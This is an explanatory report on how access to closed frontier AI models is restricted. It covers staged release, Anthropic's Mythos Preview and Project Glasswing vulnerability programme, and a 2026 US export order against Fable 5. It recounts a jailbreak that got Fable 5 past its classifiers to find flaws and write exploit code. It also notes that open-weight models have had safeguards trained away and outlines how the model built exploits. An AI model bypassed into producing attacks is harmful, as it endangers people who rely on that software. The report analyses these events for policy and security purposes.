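# Restrictions on closed frontier AI models: who gets access, and what this does to open and decentralised AI

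## Closed models, open weights and the ways access is controlled

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the American companies with the clearest lead, keep their strongest models closed. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running on the company's computers, or a licensed host's, and never receive a copy. By 2025 these companies generally sold access to their finished models to anyone who would pay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, and over the following months developers held some models back or offered them to chosen customers first. The US government began to influence which customers they chose.

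People shut out of a closed model can look to models that some developers publish for anyone to download, or to models that some groups train jointly on machines belonging to many owners. How well either kind can replace a closed frontier model depends partly on what a model physically is and who holds it.

### Weights, APIs and levels of access

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the adjustable numbers used in those operations. Before training, they produce meaningless output. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust the weights little by little until the output becomes useful.

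The weights are also the part worth guarding. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that outsiders can often look up or reconstruct a model's design and supporting code, but that producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without paying to develop it, and needs only enough computing power to run it.

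Most businesses that use a closed model reach it through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which their own software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. Between total secrecy and full publication lie several arrangements, which the same review illustrates with examples from around 2025:

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
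| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model a little further for a special task | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download the weights, run them and change them | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | Also examine how the developer made the model, sometimes under limits on use | BigScience's BLOOM |

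The top four rows describe closed models. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source", although people often use the two interchangeably. Open-source software normally comes with its code and a permissive licence. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence terms, so Llama is open-weight but, by the usual standard, not open source.

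### Why a closed model can vanish and released weights cannot

Every use of a closed model passes through its host. The host can block an account, release a corrected version to all users at once, or shut the service down. If the host cuts off access, a product built on the API stops working, and the customer has no copy of the model to run instead.

Publishing weights ends that control. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, described the consequences in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. Users can adapt the model in ways the developer never planned, and they can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone, which matters to hospitals and banks. The developer can no longer see what users do with the model or take it back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models "come with no undo button." In 2023 the French company Mistral AI released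 its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies directly to one another, so no single party can stop the sharing. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get the model from any surviving copy.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing, using far less money and skill than it took to build the model. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that people have already retrained many open-weight models for harmful tasks or removed their safeguards.

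The contrast between open and closed models has limits. A very large open-weight model usually needs a commercial data centre to run, and NTIA treats size as one factor in whether legal takedown requests can have any effect. Closed models can be jailbroken, which means getting them to do what their safeguards forbid. A thief who stole closed weights could also remove the safeguards, and would have a stronger model than most downloadable ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that no publicly confirmed theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, but that it is doubtful whether current data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

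### Where access can be limited

AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the interface lets the developer enforce rules on use, watch for violations and revoke access. A developer or a government can limit access at six points.

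- Whether to release the model at all. Google gave outsiders no direct way to use Flamingo.
- To whom. In June 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 first to "a small group of trusted partners", at the US government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article critical of the government's role.
- In which countries. Under a US rule of January 2025, a company would have needed a licence to send the weights of its most advanced closed model to a firm based in Brazil, but not to one based in Japan that met security conditions.
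- For what uses. Anyone may download BLOOM, under a licence that restricts what they do with it.
- With what filters on requests and answers. A separate program can stop a request for help with a nerve agent before it reaches the model, and a second check can catch a dangerous answer on the way out.
- At what price. A university laboratory that cannot afford the API has permission to use the model and still goes without. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes the general argument that access depends on users' resources and on how usable a system is, as well as on the developer's decision to release it.

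Publishing the weights removes most of these controls. A licence still binds people who respect it, though NTIA notes that use restrictions can be hard to enforce. Filters remain only if whoever runs the model keeps them. Users buy or rent hardware instead of paying the developer for access.

The developer usually decides who gets access to a model, which gives it power over the people who check its work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a new model, because an auditor who publishes unflattering results might otherwise fear losing access to the next one. The 2026 MAIAM proposal would have regulators administer the tiers of access. Either scheme might restrict access just as tightly, but a company could no longer use the restrictions to reward friendly partners.

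### Two things people call decentralised AI

*Defining Decentralization* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of "decentralised". It lists systems as different as collaborative training, blockchain-assisted AI and federated learning, in which participants help train a model while keeping their data to themselves. Two meanings of the word are relevant to restricted models.

In one form of decentralisation, many parties run and adapt weights that a single developer trained and published. Thousands of people may run DeepSeek R1 on their own terms, and DeepSeek cannot stop them. But they did not make it, and if DeepSeek kept its next model closed, they would have to find another supplier or keep using the old one.

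Many parties can also train a model together, each contributing computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classes OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 as distributed, because one company coordinated the work across several data centres. It reserves "decentralised" for training on computing power that a community provides, without a central coordinating entity, and gives the 2024 model INTELLECT-1 as an example. The technical methods overlap, but decentralised training may be harder to govern. A government that wanted to stop GPT-4.5 could have gone to one company, while a training run with many independent contributors may have no single organisation to approach.

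It is common to adapt downloaded weights but uncommon to train frontier models jointly. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, draws on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found working alternatives at every layer of the industry except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

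### Safety, openness and concentration

Arguments about restrictions appeal to three goals, and each needs a definition that someone can check against events.

Safety here means less misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons, and less loss of control, where models act in ways their developers cannot stop. It is useful to compare what an attacker can do under a restriction with what the same attacker could do without it. NTIA applies this reasoning to open weights and calls it marginal risk. It counts a risk from open weights only if it goes beyond those already posed by closed models, other technology such as search engines, and existing open-weight models. The last condition is hard to meet at present because advanced open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). An attacker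 refused a closed model may therefore soon be able to use a comparable open-weight one.

Marginal risk has weaknesses as a test. Many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, which assessing them one at a time would miss. NTIA also rejects the inference that one unsafe model justifies publishing another. Evidence tends to come late, because researchers mostly study models that are already public and can say much less about the next one.

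A model's openness depends on who can use it, who can study it and who can modify it, and a model can be more open in some of these ways than in others. A cheap API sold worldwide lets a great many people use a model, but researchers can study it only from the outside, and customers can modify it only as far as the developer permits. A restriction may also keep out people who look for flaws, even if it doesn't affect ordinary customers.

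Concentration means how few firms control the supply of models. One can assess it by counting the firms able to offer a model of a given ability and checking whether a customer cut off by one could switch to another. Concentration is separate from openness because ten rival companies could all sell closed models, and a whole industry could depend on one company's open weights.

The goals conflict in some cases but not all. The Singapore Consensus warns that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power. It also lists easier safety research as a benefit of open weights, so a restriction meant to protect the public can also reduce the number of people checking the model. Attackers can also study open weights to find vulnerabilities in closed models of similar design.

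### From GPT-2 to the AI Diffusion Rule

Developers were withholding models well before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, but published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and flood social media with abuse. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November. This is the best-known early case of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and observes what happens between them.

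OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access, under non-commercial legal agreements or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how readily people fell for machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at uses by terrorists and extremists. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported minimal evidence of misuse by the end of the delay. They found some talk of misuse on public forums, mostly from people without the skills to carry it out, but conceded that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. It is therefore unclear whether the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent. The delay could limit access only until others built a similar model, and students at Brown University built and published one before the nine months were up, partly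 to show that it could be done.

A staged release can also fail through a leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and they leaked 12 days later, as Irene Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The leading American companies settled on APIs for their language models, and by 2025 general API access was the norm for a new closed model. The main conditions were payment and agreement to the terms of service.

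In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which set the first US export controls on model weights. It covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, a threshold meant to catch the next generation of models. Exporting their weights would require a licence, which officials would refuse by default except for the United States and 18 allied destinations. Companies based in those places could also hold the weights in most other countries if they met security conditions.

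The rule exempted open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of none trained above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks. The Bureau also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one for free. The rule restricted where copies of the weights could go but put no new restrictions on API access, so foreign customers could keep sending requests. The export controls of June 2026, by contrast, took two Anthropic models away from the public altogether.

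Companies never had to comply with the controls on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised a formal repeal and a replacement in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), but neither followed quickly. GAO, Congress's audit office, later found that the announcement had only begun the repeal process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Commerce Department sent a draft final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

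## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing: a developer withholds a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and software organisations access to the model to find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic made this choice itself, though it was also discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials. It published a 244-page description of the model, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a description without releasing the model commercially.

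OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 because of what people might do with it. Anthropic had test results showing what Mythos Preview could already do.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, read private data or take control of the machine. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. Earlier Claude models were far better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks was one of the main reasons for its limited release.

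*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then screened out trivial reports.

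The Firefox test gives the most direct comparison between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. A second test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from 1 (basic) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically to do this, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Any company that improves its model's coding may therefore also make it better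 at hacking.

One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could send a start value about two billion positions from the real one, which overflowed the arithmetic. The system treated that one number as both below a gap and above everything received. It deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

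Some of the flaws the model found were less dangerous. Carlini and colleagues thought a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, would be hard to turn into an attack. The model failed to build a working exploit for another flaw, in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic held back the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove what it had known and when. Other organisations soon provided some confirmation. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 after a search with Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. The difference is large, although the searches covered different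 versions and so were not a controlled comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticises Anthropic for keeping its data private. The Firefox test measured exploiting vulnerabilities rather than finding them, so its result could be correct even if Schneier is right.

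### Partners and terms

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services run large cloud services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple make hardware, and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose these organisations because their systems contain a great many targets for attackers, so one repair can protect many users. It gives no formal selection criteria. Maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, could apply through a separate scheme.

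Participants were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their code and testing their own systems, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

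Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

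### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced its counterpart, Project Daybreak, in June with partners who aim to "Patch the Planet". OpenAI also vets security users through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme and gives those it approves a model with guardrails adjusted for security work. Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password tested this version of ChatGPT 5.5 for Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*.

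Anthropic at first chose a set of organisations and gave them a model that nobody else could use. OpenAI checked people who wanted to do security work, including individual researchers, and changed what the model would do for those who passed. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when it made Glasswing part of a programme that individuals can apply to.

### The case for a head start

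The argument for withholding Mythos Preview begins with the fact that attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a patch, test it and wait for everyone to install it. A model can help both sides find the same flaw equally quickly, so if both got the model on the same day, attackers would probably do better in the first months.

The developer gives the model to defenders first. They use it to find and patch flaws while the developer builds safeguards to block dangerous requests. By the time access widens, attackers with the same ability have fewer flaws left to exploit. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare such models with fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive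 tool.

The plan assumes that no rival or publisher of open weights will release a model with the same ability before the patches are in place, that nobody will steal the weights, and that participants will not misuse their access. It also assumes that the participants are responsible for the software that attackers would target, and that they can repair flaws fast enough to benefit from the lead.

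Anthropic said in its May update that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If open-weight models trail the closed frontier by several months, as the Singapore Consensus estimated, defenders have months to finish their repairs before anyone can download a comparable model.

Releasing a patch creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched. A head start therefore has to give developers time to write patches and users time to install them.

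### Seven months of patching

The public record covers mainly open-source software. By late May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, but companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German AI news site, points out that these repairs never appear in Anthropic's public figures. Project Glasswing may therefore have achieved much more than the public record shows.

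Anthropic publishes a dashboard of candidate flaws that its models find in open-source projects. On 2 November it listed 37,966 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent without this outside check, and had released patches for 629, about 12% of the reported flaws. On 22 May they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to the dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

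The press reported a much lower number. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted only 217 flaws marked fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. VulnCheck took these numbers from Anthropic's ledger, which lists the status of each flaw. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity calls the result a "staggering failure" and notes that the ledger gained just 15 fixes in two months.

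The ledger probably undercounts the patches. Over those same two months, the dashboard's count of released patches rose from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629. Many reports were also recent, since Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after early September, and it normally allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells vulnerability data, but either count supports its main point that, after seven months, maintainers had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

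Maintainers' limited time slowed the fixing of flaws. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Poor reports added to their workload. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by November, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Maintainers who trust the model's ratings may spend their time on the wrong repairs.

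AI can also write patches, but less reliably. Mierczuk and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complicated vulnerabilities under varying conditions. Both had low success rates, often closing only some of the routes an attacker could take or adding code that passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. Companies fixing their own code fared better. Anthropic reported that customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. A head start seems to help organisations that own their code and employ people to repair it much more than it helps volunteers.

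### Attackers and rivals

Security organisations give each publicly known security flaw a number in a shared catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). By mid-November the catalogue had more than 100,000 entries for 2026, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports VulnCheck's view that researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. According to VulnCheck figures in *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026), the share that attackers exploit held steady at about 1.4%.

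A steady share is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the total doubles, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws, roughly 1,400 this year against fewer than 700 last year. Loupia adds that attackers have become faster. The 1.4% figure covers flaws from every source, and Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview, so nobody knows what the share would have been if it had released the model widely.

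The flaws credited to Anthropic are more relevant, but there are few of them. VulnCheck counted 442, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two, compared with about six expected at the general rate. Defenders may have had a successful head start and repaired the flaws first. The low number could also be because the flaws were of little use to attackers, as Garrity suspects, or because some are too recent for attackers to have exploited yet.

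There is better evidence that others could find flaws too. Other people and other tools account for nearly all of the year's AI-assisted discoveries. VulnCheck noted in June that the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. By September the ledger listed 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic. Some of those 18 may have been found without AI, and none of this shows that rival tools could build exploits as well as Mythos Preview. But because many others could already find flaws, the case for the restriction now has to rest mainly on exploit-building.

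A better test of the head start would count how many of the flaws that Mythos Preview can exploit had been patched by users when a comparable model became widely available. Anthropic has the list of flaws, but nobody has published such a count.

### Tying access to capability

The head-start argument supports a temporary restriction. A more general argument is that the stronger a model is, the fewer people should be able to use it freely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, applies this idea by proposing three tiers of access. The first, for learning, offers deliberately limited models that anyone may download. The second, for research and development, requires registration and monitoring, which become stricter as models get stronger. The third is for frontier models, which only vetted organisations may use, through a controlled service that keeps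 records and can cut off their access.

A system receives a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four scales: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious a failure would be in its field, and its intended use together with its demonstrated safety. Its overall tier is the highest of the four. A model sold for teaching would still be in tier 3 if it could build exploits as Mythos Preview does. Toh and Jain write the limit on access as X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X is the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous download by anyone. The ceiling B falls with greater capability (C), autonomy (A) or domain stakes (D), and rises with demonstrated safety (S).

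The scheme is attractive because it treats a classroom model differently from an exploit-building model. But its formula gives only a direction, so it cannot be used to decide whether 50 organisations or 5,000 should have had access to Mythos Preview, which was the practical question in April.

It also leaves out small organisations and independent researchers. A small hospital or a two-person software company may need protection as much as a bank does, but is less likely to pass a vetting process. Independent researchers find flaws that large companies miss or would rather not discuss. Attackers, meanwhile, don't need approval to use whatever other models they can get. Toh and Jain concede that limiting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and they propose a broad second tier and vetted access for researchers to reduce this effect.

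Anthropic's answer has been to widen its programmes. In August it set up a $35 million fund of free usage for open-source developers, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported. On 6 October it reorganised its vetting into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
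|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

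An independent researcher with a paid account and a government photo ID can now use Mythos models for defensive work, which answers much of the objection. Individuals still cannot join the tier for exploit development, but a small testing firm can if it has a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work, and meets security requirements such as background checks. A company with no security staff can hire an approved firm to do the work. Two days after introducing the tiers, Anthropic offered open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The scans can help maintainers, but they also add work for those who already have more reports than they can handle.

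The other response is to sell the public a version with the dangerous abilities blocked. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos. Less than three weeks later it released one new model in two forms. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as the restricted version. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously and that they might block some legitimate security work. Fable 5 gave small defenders a frontier model for work the safeguards allowed, but anyone who got past the safeguards could use abilities of the kind Anthropic had withheld in April.

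## The June 2026 export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, US officials concluded that someone had bypassed its safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department partly exempted Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

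### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The model's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of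 all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. Officials said they spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to a Politico account summarised in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models and offered no details of the threat. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign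 military intelligence* reported.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Extending one to every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

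The letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the last a deemed export. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in the same building, US law treats that as an export to Brazil. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

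To comply, Anthropic would therefore have had to know the citizenship or immigration status of each person using the models, which it had no reliable way to check in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an account with an American address might belong to a student on a visa. Business customers made this harder, because their software sends requests for many employees and clients whom Anthropic never deals with. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might have to control access through internal tools and autonomous agents as well as direct logins.

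Breaking the order could have brought criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could apply for licences, but under the regulation Lutnick cited, officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The company's realistic way to restore access was to persuade the government to change the order.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that this might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

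### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives questioned how the department had used it in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They noted that the section also requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies a technology for control. They asked whether Commerce had taken those steps and, if not, what entitled it to skip them.

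The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces under the Act. It allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence agency or support certain military uses. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* gives the section's text and names agencies such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. It also covers other countries, including Belarus, Iran and North Korea.

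The danger Lutnick cited is credible, since a military spy agency would have obvious uses for a model that builds exploits. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered a Canadian programmer and a hospital in Norway. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the military-intelligence risk had a factual basis in the public record, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent."

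One argument for the wider scope is that spy agencies can work through front companies in friendly countries, so a ban limited to hostile countries would be easy to evade. Export attorney Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out a related case for acting first. If officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the exports and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is a good argument for speed in an emergency, but it does not establish legal authority if using the models was never an export.

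### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law controls "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 controlled model weights. Mayer Brown says the June order would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick did not say which controlled item Fable 5 was supposedly needed to develop, produce or use.

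Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, particular answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but API users never receive them, so controlling them would affect some of Anthropic's employees and none of its ordinary customers. Particular answers might also qualify as technology if they contained information needed to make or use controlled hacking tools. That would not justify blocking unrelated answers, such as those about tax returns, unless officials could show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. To shut out foreign customers altogether, the government had to treat access to the running model as an export.

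Commerce had long taken the opposite view of remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no controlled technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Fable 5's customers were in much the same position as users of other online software.

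Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed new authority. The bill is evidence of this, but not proof, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt about whether an agency already has it.

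Commerce could answer that a model's outputs give away some of its technology, since a rival can collect many of them and use them to train its own model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this defence and compares it with the treatment of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison damages the government's case because object code is a complete working copy of the program, while API access to Fable 5 provides only the model's answers.

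Lawyers differed on the order's legality. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground" and could also raise free-speech problems. Rozenshtein found at least a plausible legal framework for it, though he wrote before the letter became public. Commerce also had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could have used a category reserved for new technologies to publish a control listing the technical features that concerned it, so that every developer would know what was restricted.

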